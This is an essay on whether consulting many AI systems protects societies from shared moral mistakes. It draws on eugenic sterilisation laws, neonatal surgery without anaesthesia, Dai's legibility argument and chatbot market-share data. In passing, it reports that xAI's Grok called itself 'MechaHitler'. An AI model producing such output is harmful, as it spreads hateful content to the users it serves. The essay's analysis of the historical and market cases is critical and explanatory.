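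People affected by an error sometimes can't raise it because they have no words for it. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) discusses the case of Carmita Wood, who left a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no accepted name for what had happened, so she gave personal reasons, and the authorities rejected her claim. Later she met other women who had been through the same thing, and the group settled on the term "sexual harassment". Fricker says that people suffer an injustice when they can't make sense of their own experience because people like them have had too little part in forming their society's shared concepts.

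A digital mind might be in a worse position than Wood. It would have learned words such as "pain" and "fear" from humans, who developed them to describe human lives. If something was bad for it in a way no human had experienced, it might sincerely answer no when asked whether it was in pain, and so might every rival model. Asking more models would only make the denial look better supported. But a system that feels nothing would also say no if it answered honestly, so the missing concept is a reason to be cautious about these answers, not evidence of hidden suffering.

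In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that leaders are likely to go ahead without solving it. Dai argues that work on the problems everyone can see may do harm. If leaders are waiting for those problems to be solved before they release a powerful AI system, solving them brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems leaders haven't noticed. With the bill, settling the visible dispute about weights could likewise make matters worse. The committee had been holding back because its advisers disagreed, and once they agree on a thousandth, it passes a law that counts the wrong things.

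Several commenters doubted that leaders wait at all. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If the legislature would pass the bill whatever its advisers said, settling the dispute about weights would not delay it and might improve the law a little.

The reaction to Dai's post is slight evidence that capable people can overlook a simple idea. One reader called the argument simple and obvious but had never heard it before. Another comment noted that nobody had cited an earlier statement of it, although people had seriously discussed catastrophic risks from AI for two or three decades. Those people disagreed about a great deal. The lack of a citation doesn't establish that the argument was new, though, and Dai suspected that somebody might have made it before.

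### Do AI tools narrow the questions people pursue?

A presupposition or omission does more damage if relying on AI also makes people less likely to look beyond it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of "monocultures of knowing", in which scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. Something similar happened when online studies became popular in social science. Questionnaires are easy to put online, but behaviour is hard to observe there, so researchers came to rely more on self-reports.

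The scientists may not notice the narrowing. Messeri and Crockett describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses when they are exploring only those that AI can test. A large number of new results strengthens the illusion. Research on digital minds seems vulnerable to this, because asking a model another thousand questions takes almost no time or money, while working out what the questions leave out is slow and may produce nothing publishable.

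Some evidence points to narrowing in science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5 per cent smaller than research that did not. The difference is modest, and much of the AI in those papers was software for analysing data rather than an assistant that answers questions.

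In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin used a simulation to find out when shared advice does harm. Each of 100 simulated research teams had a plan of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision could depend on several others. In each round, a team copied its most successful neighbour, tried reversing a decision within its own expertise, or asked an AI system. A team kept a change only if it improved the plan. The AI covered ten of the 20 decisions and told every team to copy those ten from the most successful team in the community. The researchers ran each version of the simulation 1,000 times.

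The uniform advice made the teams' plans 25 per cent less diverse on average. It reliably improved the final results only when the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten, the teams used AI in moderation, and they had limited expertise. When the two sets of decisions depended more on each other, the advice helped little and heavy use did harm. Teams with broad expertise often gained at first but ended up worse off than teams without AI, because they had all settled on a mediocre plan too early.

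Fazelpour and colleagues then had the AI copy from a randomly chosen team in the top tenth, which is somewhat like a market with several good advisers. This worked well when the two halves were separable, which the researchers take as some support for a variety of models. It did not help when the halves were entangled, because all the advice was still chosen without regard to the rest of a team's plan. The legislator's problem looks entangled, since nobody can settle how much weight a conversation deserves separately from whether to count conversations.

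A personalised AI did better. For each team, it found the single change to the ten decisions it covered that would most improve the team's plan, and this helped even on entangled problems. When teams used it lightly, they stayed as diverse as they would have been without AI, or slightly more so. These teams did better still when they spent their own efforts on the decisions the AI did not cover.

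The simulation can't contain a question that nobody has thought of, because its designers fixed all 20 decisions in advance. But its rules do determine what would happen if every team shared a presupposition. Suppose all the teams began with the same answer to one decision, and none had the expertise to reverse it. An AI that copies from successful teams could never change that answer, however many teams it chose from, because they would all have the same one. The personalised AI could change it if the decision was one of its ten, because it tests changes that no team has made.

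It can do this only because it has an exact measure of how much each change would improve the plan. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic even for science, and that real personalisation may reinforce people's existing beliefs. A philosophical adviser could propose counting models instead of conversations, but nobody could measure whether that change improved the bill.

### Who could raise the missing question?

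The pluralist's best hope is to bring in outsiders. Messeri and Crockett report that scientists from similar backgrounds mistook their shared outlook for a neutral one, and that people could identify the uniformity only after science became more diverse. They told Scientific American that a group with many kinds of minds working on a problem is more likely to spot false assumptions. A biologist who studies ants might ask the committee whether to count the ants or the colony. A Buddhist philosopher who denies that anyone has a lasting self might object to counting selves at all.

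Specialists in ant colonies or Buddhism don't need to be better at ethics than the AI advisers. They only need to be used to a different problem, and the question they raise would be valuable even if their own answer to it were wrong. But a legislator may see no need to invite them, since every leading model has been trained on text about both subjects. An assistant asked for a figure per conversation still has no particular reason to mention either. Outsiders also share many assumptions with everyone else, as independent institutions have at times in the past.

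The legislator could instead ask the models to list what their answers take for granted. Collingwood thought philosophers should work in much the same way, going back from an answer to the question behind it and then to what that question presupposes. A model can do this in seconds. It would quite likely work in the example, because the literature already discusses the choice between models and conversations.

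But any answer has very many presuppositions. The three figures also depend on the assumptions that the law will be enforced, that a day is a sensible period to measure and that human lives are a suitable standard. A long list of presuppositions would include the important one without making it stand out, and a short list would probably contain those that people have already criticised most. Rival models might well produce the same short list. Similarly, when Parikh asked models to name an unusual fruit, they mostly named the same few.

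Researchers could test how well this works on presuppositions that people later rejected. They would train a model only on text written before anyone had questioned a particular presupposition, ask it to list what debaters of the time took for granted, and check whether that presupposition appeared near the top. They would also need to count false alarms, since a model that flagged every assumption would catch every hidden mistake but be useless to a committee. Success would support the pluralists' case by showing that models can find gaps that their training text does not point out.

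A system trained mostly on texts from a tradition that gives little importance to separate individuals might describe the service's conversations as parts of one activity without being prompted. Han and Liu's finding that answers cluster by language is some evidence that training texts matter. But such a system would have its own presuppositions, and its developer could remove much of the difference by training it to please the same customers as everyone else. The legislator would also have to let the system reframe the question, because if it had to fill in a form with a space for "weight per conversation", it would give a fourth figure.

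Dai is sceptical that spreading power over AI more widely would help. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists neglected problems, many of them philosophical, and Dai hopes that future AI advisers may understand them even if most people don't. When a commenter proposed organisations to spread power over AI, Dai replied that this would make almost everything on the list worse, and asked whether the average person was more likely than the head of an AI company to care about the foundations of ethics.

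The average person probably isn't, but raising a missing question depends less on the average person than on the most unusual person who can get a hearing. A society with more centres of power has more places where that person might be heard. Dai's objection is stronger at the next stage, when many people with little interest in the question have to act on it.

Dai also suggests persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. A legislature that believed this could still pass the bill, but it might make the law expire after ten years unless renewed, define the protected beings loosely enough for a court to include new ones, and pay a few people to look for questions the committee had not asked. The expiry date would be useful even if nobody could say what was wrong with the law, because the legislature would have to reconsider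 it whether or not its advisers disagreed.

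## Have many independent institutions shared a mistake before?

Separate institutions have made the same moral mistake for decades without any one authority telling them to. In the twentieth century, governments of rival parties and rival countries passed laws to sterilise people against their will, aiming to improve the population. Into the 1980s, hospitals in several countries operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. Like the law on digital minds, both mistakes concerned who can be harmed or what others owe them. These cases can show what the institutions had in common and what dissenters needed to be heard, but not how often pluralism fails, because they were chosen as examples of its failure.

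### Eugenics

Eugenics was the attempt to improve a population by influencing who had children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. Its supporters believed that insanity and "feeble-mindedness" were mostly inherited, and they often believed the same of alcoholism and crime. Many also believed that the state could stop people from having children for the good of later generations. According to *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?*, American academics widely accepted eugenics before the First World War.

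Indiana passed the first American sterilisation law in 1907. Courts struck down several of the early state laws, so Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York State, drafted a model law that constitutional scholars reviewed. *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* describes how Virginia based its 1924 law closely on this draft, the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, and many other states then passed similar laws. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at over 60,000 people sterilised under programmes in 32 states. Utah's programme lasted well into the 1970s.

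*Buck v. Bell* was a contest between two sides only in form. Carrie Buck, the young woman whom Virginia wanted to sterilise, had a lawyer, and several courts heard her case. But the historian Paul Lombardo later showed that her lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and that he called no witnesses in her defence. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her, including appointees of both Republican and Democratic presidents.

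In 1932, German officials drafted a sterilisation law inspired partly by Laughlin's writings, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*, an article about a psychiatrist who worked in Germany at the time. The Nazis took power the next year and issued a compulsory law on 14 July 1933. German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it.

The Nordic democracies passed their own laws in the same years. Saura (2020), in *Race biology*, gives these dates:

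| Country | First sterilisation law | End |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1929 | 1967 for people with mental disabilities, 1972 for criminals |
| Norway | 1934 | 1977 |
| Sweden | 1934 | 1976 |
| Finland | 1935 | 1970 |
| Iceland | 1937 | 1975 |

The laws varied in severity. Norway's original law, for example, allowed compulsory sterilisation only in cases of severe mental disability.

These countries had separate parliaments and universities, and their parties disagreed on many issues. Yet Norway's parliament passed its law almost unanimously, and in Sweden, the Social Democratic and Conservative leaders both supported founding a state institute for race biology in 1921. People could also support the same policy for different reasons. Karl Kristian Steincke, a Danish Social Democrat who became minister of justice, thought the country could not afford a welfare state unless it controlled reproduction.

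The campaigners were less independent than the parliaments. Søren Hansen, a Danish police doctor, and Jon Alfred Mjøen, a Norwegian pharmacist, both joined an international eugenics committee in London. In 1912 the committee used Mjøen's programme as a model. The Swedish institute became the model for one in Berlin, and the Finnish government had the Danish law in mind when it set up a committee to consider a law for Finland. Because of these links, the five parliaments that approved similar laws within eight years count as fewer than five independent opinions, though nobody can say how many fewer.

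Some scientists objected early. The Norwegian researchers Kristine Bonnevie and Otto Lous Mohr attacked Mjøen's ideas as bad genetics and kept him out of the genetics society they founded in 1919, but the legislators used his ideas anyway. In Denmark, the geneticist Wilhelm Johannsen told the government's sterilisation commission that alcoholism was not hereditary. But Saura describes Johannsen's objections as theoretical rather than practical, and the commission's work still led to the law of 1929.

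Criticism of the genetics could leave the policy standing, as a calculation from the period shows. Suppose that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, so that only people who inherited it from both parents were affected. If *q* is the frequency of the gene, then *q*² is the share of people affected. If none of them has children, the gene's frequency after *n* generations is

*q* / (1 + *nq*)

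If 1 person in 100 has a recessive condition, *q* is 0.1, and sterilising everyone affected would take about 22 generations to reduce the share to 1 in 1,000. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917, which made sterilisation look very slow. But the same formula gives a 17 per cent fall in the first generation, which a supporter could call a good start. Neither figure helps to decide whether a state may sterilise someone who objects.

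Nordic geneticists had abandoned eugenics by about 1950, according to Saura, but the laws lasted another two decades or more. Gunnar Dahlberg, who took over the Swedish institute in 1935, wrote popular books against racial doctrines, but Sweden still expanded its sterilisation law in 1941. Finland replaced its law, which officials seldom enforced, with a stricter one in 1951. By then sterilisation no longer depended on scientists' support. Officials already had procedures for reviewing applications, and many of the people affected lived in institutions and had little political influence. Nazi crimes discredited eugenics, but the laws probably ended only when patients' consent came to matter more.

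### Where opponents limited the harm

In Britain, where Galton had started the eugenics movement, the House of Commons rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89. A government committee recommended voluntary sterilisation in 1934, but Parliament never legalised it.

British doctors understood heredity no better than doctors elsewhere. *The Sterilisation of the Unfit*, a 1913 medical journal article, reported that many doctors considered insanity and feeble-mindedness hereditary. But it called sterilisation a drastic step that would take away a natural right. Much of the political opposition also came from people who objected to the policy whatever the truth about heredity. Many in the Labour movement suspected that doctors would mostly sterilise the poor, though a Labour MP had introduced the sterilisation bill. Catholics objected on religious grounds, and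 Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation in an encyclical at the end of 1930.

Catholics limited the harm in the United States too. They helped defeat several sterilisation bills in Louisiana. Pierce Butler, the only Catholic on the Supreme Court, was the only justice to vote for Carrie Buck, although he gave no reasons. By Tabery and colleagues' count, 16 of the 48 states never had a sterilisation programme. If Congress had been able to impose Virginia's law on the whole country, those states would have had one. Plurality succeeded here without anyone having to win the argument nationally.

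The Church was useful here because its starting point differed from that of the eugenicists, not because it was generally right about reproduction. The encyclical that condemned compulsory sterilisation also condemned contraception. A supporter of birth control could think the Church was often wrong about such matters and still be glad that such an influential institution opposed the eugenicists. The Church is a historical example of the independent adviser who may be worth having despite a poor record.

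However, such opponents needed the power to block a law. The German government adopted its law in July 1933 but delayed publication until it had signed a treaty with the Vatican that month. Catholic objections could affect the timing but could not stop a dictatorship from enacting the law. In the Nordic countries, nearly everyone was at least nominally Lutheran, so the Catholic Church had little influence.

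Britain also put eugenic ideas into law. The Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, in force until 1959, allowed the authorities to confine people they classed as mentally defective, partly to prevent them from having children. The opponents of the 1931 bill had stopped one use of eugenic ideas without persuading the country that the ideas were wrong.

### Surgery on newborns

The belief that newborns don't feel pain in a way that matters had no comparable movement campaigning for it, but it seemed to follow from what doctors knew. In *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, a review first published in 1987, Anand and Hickey (1988) traced the belief to several arguments. Early studies had concluded that a newborn's response to a painful stimulus did not involve the cortex, the outer part of the brain. Newborns might not remember pain, and a high pain threshold might protect them during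 birth. Many of their nerves lacked a full coating of myelin, a fatty substance that speeds up signals.

Anand and Hickey replied that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin. Signals travel more slowly in a newborn's nerves, but over a shorter distance.

The observations had never clearly supported the belief. *Babies Don't Feel Pain* (Chamberlain 1999), a history by a psychologist who campaigned on the issue, describes an influential 1941 study in which Myrtle McGraw repeatedly pricked 75 children with a blunt pin between birth and the age of four. Newborns usually moved and cried, but McGraw concluded that they had only limited sensitivity to pain. Chamberlain objects that she ignored the effect of drugs given to the mothers during labour. In 1917 another psychologist, Mary Blanton, had watched newborns defend themselves against needles and concluded that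 they were more advanced than people had thought. These studies illustrate Mill's point that people need discussion to work out what experience means.

In one common operation, surgeons close a blood vessel near a premature baby's heart. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s which found that 77 per cent of newborns having this operation received only a muscle relaxant, or a relaxant with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. The relaxant paralysed the babies, so they looked calm to the surgeon and could not cry or pull away, which would have been the most obvious evidence against the practice.

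Not every hospital worked this way. Chamberlain mentions some that reported 20 years of successful anaesthesia in infants. In a letter published in the Los Angeles Times as *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991), a senior member of a newborn unit in California called it baseless to say that almost all premature babies had gone without anaesthetic. Anand and Hickey pointed out that textbooks on children's anaesthesia also recommended using it. Any doctor could have looked up the right answer, yet minimal or no anaesthesia remained widespread.

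Doctors at separate hospitals shared research, training and a reasonable fear of killing a fragile baby. *Fetal Pain*, a review of the debate, reports that many clinicians in the 1980s defended withholding pain relief by citing the risks of opioid drugs rather than evidence that babies were insensitive. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) surveyed specialists in Britain and Ireland. Most of the 60 who replied believed that even newborns felt pain, but they were reluctant to prescribe pain relief. A poll of doctors' beliefs would therefore have made the problem look much closer to solved than it was.

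Doctors also had some evidence that anaesthesia could be safe. In 1981 Robinson and Gregory reported that premature babies tolerated the opioid fentanyl during surgery. They justified its use by citing "philosophic objections" to operating without it, and Anand and Hickey complained that the pair had given no physiological reason. The moral objection was sound, but it didn't identify a medical benefit that a cautious anaesthetist could weigh against the risk.

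Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues at Oxford supplied that evidence in *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies had the operation near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and eight also received fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger rises in stress hormones and blood sugar, and broke down more protein on the second and third days after surgery. They also had more circulatory and metabolic complications. The trial was small, and Anand and his colleagues wrote only that fentanyl "may be associated with an improved postoperative outcome". But in his Oxford thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn*, Anand had already described two other trials, with 36 and 13 newborns, in which anaesthesia also reduced the stress response.

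Meanwhile, parents had started to object. Jill Lawson learned that surgeons had operated on her premature son Jeffrey in 1985 with a paralytic but no anaesthetic. According to Chamberlain, the anaesthetist told her that nobody had ever shown that premature babies feel pain. Jeffrey died, and Lawson took the story to the press. In *To know where we came from*, Andersen (2020) considers such personal stories as important as the research in changing practice. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that safe methods of anaesthesia existed for newborns, and that doctors should decide whether to use them by the same medical criteria as for older patients.

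Opinion then changed quickly. In *Neonatal pain* (1993), a survey of 352 specialists in newborn care, almost all said that even the most premature infants could perceive pain, and most said they always advocated anaesthesia during surgery. Practice outside the operating theatre has changed less. A 2017 trial protocol, *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, cites figures showing that infants in intensive care undergo an average of ten painful procedures a day and receive specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time.

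The philosophical question was still open when the guidance changed. Anand and Hickey wrote that none of their evidence showed whether newborns experience pain as older children and adults do. Doctors could act without an answer because the stress response was dangerous whatever the baby felt. If anaesthesia had spared the babies pain but had not changed their hormone levels or recovery, the Oxford trial would have shown no benefit, and the old practice might have lasted much longer.

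### What the successful dissenters had

In both cases, people had stated the better answer long before it prevailed. People reached different conclusions and decision-makers could hear them, as the pluralist argument requires, but the disagreement did not lead to correction.

Timing made a large difference. British opponents of sterilisation only had to stop a bill, and they could do so even though they disagreed about religion and class. Swedish critics after 1934 had to persuade parliament to repeal a law it had already passed. Someone who doubts a law on digital minds would similarly have a much better chance of stopping it before it passes than of getting it repealed.

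Successful dissenters also held positions that did not depend on the people they criticised. The eugenicists could not remove a bishop from office, and Lawson had no medical career to lose. The Norwegian geneticists were also independent, but they had no votes to offer, and their objections were about a science few legislators understood. Anand's advantage was that he measured something doctors already cared about, so they could accept his results without first changing their view of babies' minds.

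### Are people making such a mistake now?

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that people in liberal Western societies are probably taking part in a great moral wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing that affects very many victims and involves many members of society. Compulsory sterilisation seems to qualify, because voters, legislators and doctors all had a part in it.

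Williams points out that nearly every past society has oppressed some group, fought unnecessary wars or sanctioned torture, and that many of the people responsible thought they were acting well. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice but still kept slaves. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that the present generation is the first to make no such mistakes.

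His other argument, which does not depend on history, is that a society could be wrong about many issues, including abortion, the treatment of animals, prisons and foreign aid, and on many of them it could be wrong in either direction. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that each of 15 practices is not catastrophic, and that the 15 judgments are independent. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.95 to the power 15, or about 46 per cent, so there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe.

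Williams considers these figures conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude one another. A society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If no two of the 15 mistakes could occur together, their probabilities would add up to 75 per cent, leaving a 25 per cent chance that a society was making none of them.

One objection is that moral judgments are not independent. They come from the same upbringing and the same ways of reasoning, so a society that is right about one issue is more likely to be right about the next. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a society's outlook is basically sound and a 20 per cent chance that it is badly flawed. Each practice has a 1 per cent chance of being catastrophic if the outlook is sound, and a 21 per cent chance if it is flawed. Any one practice still has a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic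 overall, but the chance that all 15 are acceptable rises to 69 per cent.

This weakens the argument, but a 31 per cent chance of a moral catastrophe is still alarming. The mistakes would also come in clusters. In this example, a society with at least one catastrophic practice would have about 2.5 of them on average, compared with 1.4 if the judgments were independent. Its members would have trouble telling which kind of society they lived in, because they would judge it with the same flawed outlook.

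The historical argument has a different weakness. Williams judges earlier societies by present values, and if values only drifted, each generation would condemn the last whether or not anyone had made progress. The change in how doctors treated newborn pain helps answer this objection, because opinion changed within a few years. Many of the doctors who began to use anaesthesia had already been practising when others did without it, and the change came from evidence and argument rather than from a new generation replacing them. The Nordic countries had free speech, elections and science when they passed their sterilisation laws, so pointing out that the Romans lacked these does little to show that modern societies are safe from similar mistakes.

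Williams recommends faster intellectual progress, especially in ethics, and a society that can change course easily. He does not recommend guarding against each possible mistake separately, because precautions against one can make another worse. He cites the Corwin Amendment as an example of what to avoid. Congress passed it in 1861 to prevent the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but the states did not ratify it. He recommends that laws expire unless legislators renew them.

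The Nordic record suggests that renewal votes would help less than Williams hopes. Sweden reconsidered its law in 1941 and Finland in 1951, and both countries made their laws broader or stricter. Dissenters need enough influence to make use of a vote. Williams also says that knowledge has to be brought together and reach the people who can act on it. Research on safe drugs for newborns, textbook advice and doctors' own belief that infants feel pain all existed by the 1980s, but many babies still had surgery without adequate anaesthesia.

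### What differs for AI systems

Correction could be much faster with AI. After 1987, thousands of anaesthetists had to learn and accept a different way of working. A developer that discovered a mistake in its model's advice could correct it for every user in one update, though an update could introduce a mistake just as quickly. Shared errors are also easier to look for in AI models. Researchers can put the same question about digital minds to every leading model in an afternoon, while the survey of British and Irish anaesthetists relied on a questionnaire and could record only what they were willing to report.

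Dissenting models, however, are far less independent than the Catholic Church. Eugenicists could not rewrite Catholic doctrine, but a developer can retrain a model that embarrasses it or annoys its customers. Open-weight models are safer from this because the developer can't recall the copies. But a model on somebody's computer has no political power, so its objection would have an effect only if people with some influence took it up.

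Evidence of harm to digital minds would be harder to find than it was for newborns. Babies have much the same nerves and stress hormones as adults, so doctors could compare the two. No known measurement would show distress in a digital mind in the same way. Its words are a poor substitute because it learned them from humans. If its developer trained it never to complain, the training would hide any distress from users, as the paralysing drug hid babies' distress in the operating theatre.

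Models trained only on old text could show whether AI spots presuppositions that people later rejected. They could also help test whether separate developers would make the same mistake. Researchers could train several models in different ways on selections from the libraries of 1930, then ask each whether a state should sterilise the "feeble-minded". The libraries would contain Catholic and other objections as well as the eugenicists' arguments. If every model still recommended sterilisation, that would be strong evidence that separate developers can reproduce the main error of an age even when their data includes dissent. If some models rejected it, researchers could check which texts and training methods had led them to do so.

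## How many different AI systems do people actually consult?

Textbook advice on newborn pain failed to change practice at many hospitals, and a dissenting AI model's answer could similarly fail to reach the legislator. How likely that is depends on which AI systems people consult.

People get AI answers in three main ways. They open an assistant such as ChatGPT, they use software whose maker pays a developer for access to a model, or they see an AI answer inside a search engine, phone or office program that they opened for another reason. Research firms publish fairly good estimates of the first kind of use and much poorer estimates of the other two.

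### Shares of the chat assistants

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) ranks seven assistants by website visits, using estimates from Similarweb. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6 per cent of the visits, Google's Gemini 24.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 11.7 per cent. DeepSeek, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot shared the remaining 7 per cent.

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. If four assistants had 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the market, this index would be 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100, or 4,200. A market with a single company scores 10,000, and one with ten equal companies scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal-sized companies that would make a market just as concentrated. For the four assistants, that number is about 2.4.

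The index for Momentic's seven shares is about 3,970, equivalent to a market of 2.5 equal-sized firms. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. In May 2025, when ChatGPT had 79 per cent of the visits, the index was about 6,350, equivalent to 1.6 firms. The market has become much less concentrated since then, mostly because rivals grew. ChatGPT's traffic in October 2026 was only 2 per cent below its level a year earlier.

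Other firms measure different things and get very different results.

| Measure | ChatGPT's share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions on websites and in apps, September 2026 (Graphite) | over 81% | over 6,600 | 1.5 at most |
| Website visits, October 2026 (Similarweb) | 56.6% | 3,970 | 2.5 |
| Users of websites and apps, May 2026 (Sensor Tower) | 46% | about 3,000 | 3.3 |

The session figure comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) and covers six assistants. The user figure is from The American Bazaar (2026), which also reports 27.7 per cent for Gemini and 10.3 per cent for Claude. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but adds about 300 sessions a month to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. User shares therefore better indicate whether people have another assistant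 available, while session shares better indicate which one they rely on.

Estimates for the smaller assistants are especially uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the app-data firm Apptopia that Grok had 15.2 per cent of the app market early in the year, but Sensor Tower put its share below 5 per cent in May. Grok had 1.9 per cent of web visits in October.

The formula for the effective number of opinions also works for unequal market shares if *n* is replaced by the equivalent number of equal-sized firms. If models' errors in philosophy were as correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured between leading companies (0.42), 2.5 equal-sized firms would be worth about 1.5 independent opinions. At the same correlation, the seven assistants would be worth only 2.0 even if they had equal shares and separate models. Making the existing models' errors independent would raise the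 figure from 1.5 to 2.5 without changing market shares, so a pluralist should probably care more about how alike the models are than about how customers divide among them.

In September 2026, ChatGPT led in 16 of the 18 countries besides the United States for which Momentic gives figures, with 64 per cent of visits in India, 65 per cent in Brazil and 68 per cent in Britain. Gemini was slightly ahead in Italy, and DeepSeek had 73 per cent of visits to these seven assistants in China, though Momentic leaves out Chinese assistants such as Doubao, which are larger there. Legislators who suspected that their own country's advisers were mistaken and checked what other parliaments had concluded might therefore often find that ChatGPT had advised those parliaments too.

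### Assistants inside other products

The leading companies are different in the market for business access to models. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. These shares correspond to about 3.5 equal-sized firms, so this market looks more varied than consumer chat. But the people who use software built on these models rarely choose the model. A parliamentary library might buy a research tool that sends every question to one developer's model, and the legislators who use it might not know which developer it is.

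Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of people in a nine-country survey had seen AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine in the past week. In the six countries with figures from earlier years, 51 per cent used a standalone assistant weekly. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) reports that 25 per cent had also seen AI summaries on their devices, and 21 per cent in social media or messaging apps.

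Website visits miss most use of Copilot and Meta AI. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found in February that 17 per cent of American adults used Copilot and 14 per cent used Meta AI. Copilot had 1.1 per cent of American visits in Momentic's ranking, because most people use it inside Windows and Microsoft's office programs. Meta AI does not appear in the ranking.

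Built-in assistants can give people a second opinion they did not ask for. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) cites Similarweb's findings that 95 per cent of ChatGPT's users also use Google and Google shows an AI summary on nearly four in ten American searches. A legislator who asked ChatGPT about digital minds and then searched for the latest research might therefore also see an answer from Gemini. This helps the pluralist's case a little, although almost everyone gets the same second opinion.

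Defaults also influence which assistants people choose. In a survey by the payments publication PYMNTS, 73 per cent of AI users with phones running Google's Android used Google's Gemini, compared with 49 per cent of those with iPhones. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* attributes the gap more to default placement than to preference. A company that controls a phone or an office program can therefore give its own model a large audience even if few people would have sought it out.

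### Using more than one assistant

Simon and colleagues found that weekly users of AI use about two systems on average. Pew's figures suggest a similar average among American adults. The shares who use each of seven chatbots add up to 116 per cent, and TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 49 per cent use any chatbot, which works out to about 2.4 chatbots per user.

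Data from phones and websites show less overlap than surveys do. Apptopia (2026) found that only about 20 per cent of people with AI apps used two or more. Aigazine, a website that republishes traffic data, reports that the share of ChatGPT's visitors who also used Gemini rose from about 9 to 23 per cent during 2025. Surveys may give higher figures because people count assistants they have tried once or that came with their computer. The average can also be two when most people use only one assistant, for example if six in ten users have one and the other four average 3.5.

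Two brands may also run on the same model. Momentic notes that Copilot sends questions to models from OpenAI and Microsoft, and that Perplexity relies on other companies' models. Someone who checked ChatGPT's answer with Copilot could be getting both answers from OpenAI's models.

None of these figures measures how often people put the same question to two assistants and compare the answers. The PYMNTS survey comes closest, because it recorded which assistants people used for particular tasks. For managing their finances, 66 per cent used ChatGPT and 54 per cent used Gemini, so at least 20 per cent must have used both. For learning and self-improvement, the shares were 70 and 60 per cent, so at least 30 per cent used both. Even these people may have asked one assistant about pensions and the other about tax. Apptopia attributes the use of several apps to people finding some better for certain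 tasks. Someone who writes code with Claude, plans holidays with Gemini and discusses moral problems with ChatGPT still gets moral advice from only one assistant.

People's reasons for using AI give them little motive to compare assistants. In the survey by Simon and colleagues, 64 per cent chose fast and easy answers as a main reason, and only 21 per cent said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Asking a second assistant and working out why it disagrees removes much of that convenience. Among people who had used AI for advice, 76 per cent trusted its advice, so most would see no need to check it.

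Comparing answers would make a large difference if one of the assistants dissented. Suppose that only an assistant with Claude's share of web visits tells people that machines might be harmed, and that a legislator picks assistants at random in proportion to those shares. The legislator has a 12 per cent chance of hearing the dissenting answer after asking one assistant and a 32 per cent chance after asking two. If the dissenting assistant has only DeepSeek's share, the chances are 3.5 and 10 per cent. The concentration index would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which assistant dissents.

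### Open-weight models

Open-weight models could preserve answers that the large companies have dropped, and they aren't far behind in ability. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap may be larger on unfamiliar problems. An earlier paper, *How far behind are open models?*, compared them on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, which developers can't train for as easily.

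Neither gap matters much for this purpose. A model only has to be good enough to present a dissenting view well, and the models of eight months ago could do that. But few people will look for a dissenting model, and most people who use open-weight models do so for other reasons.

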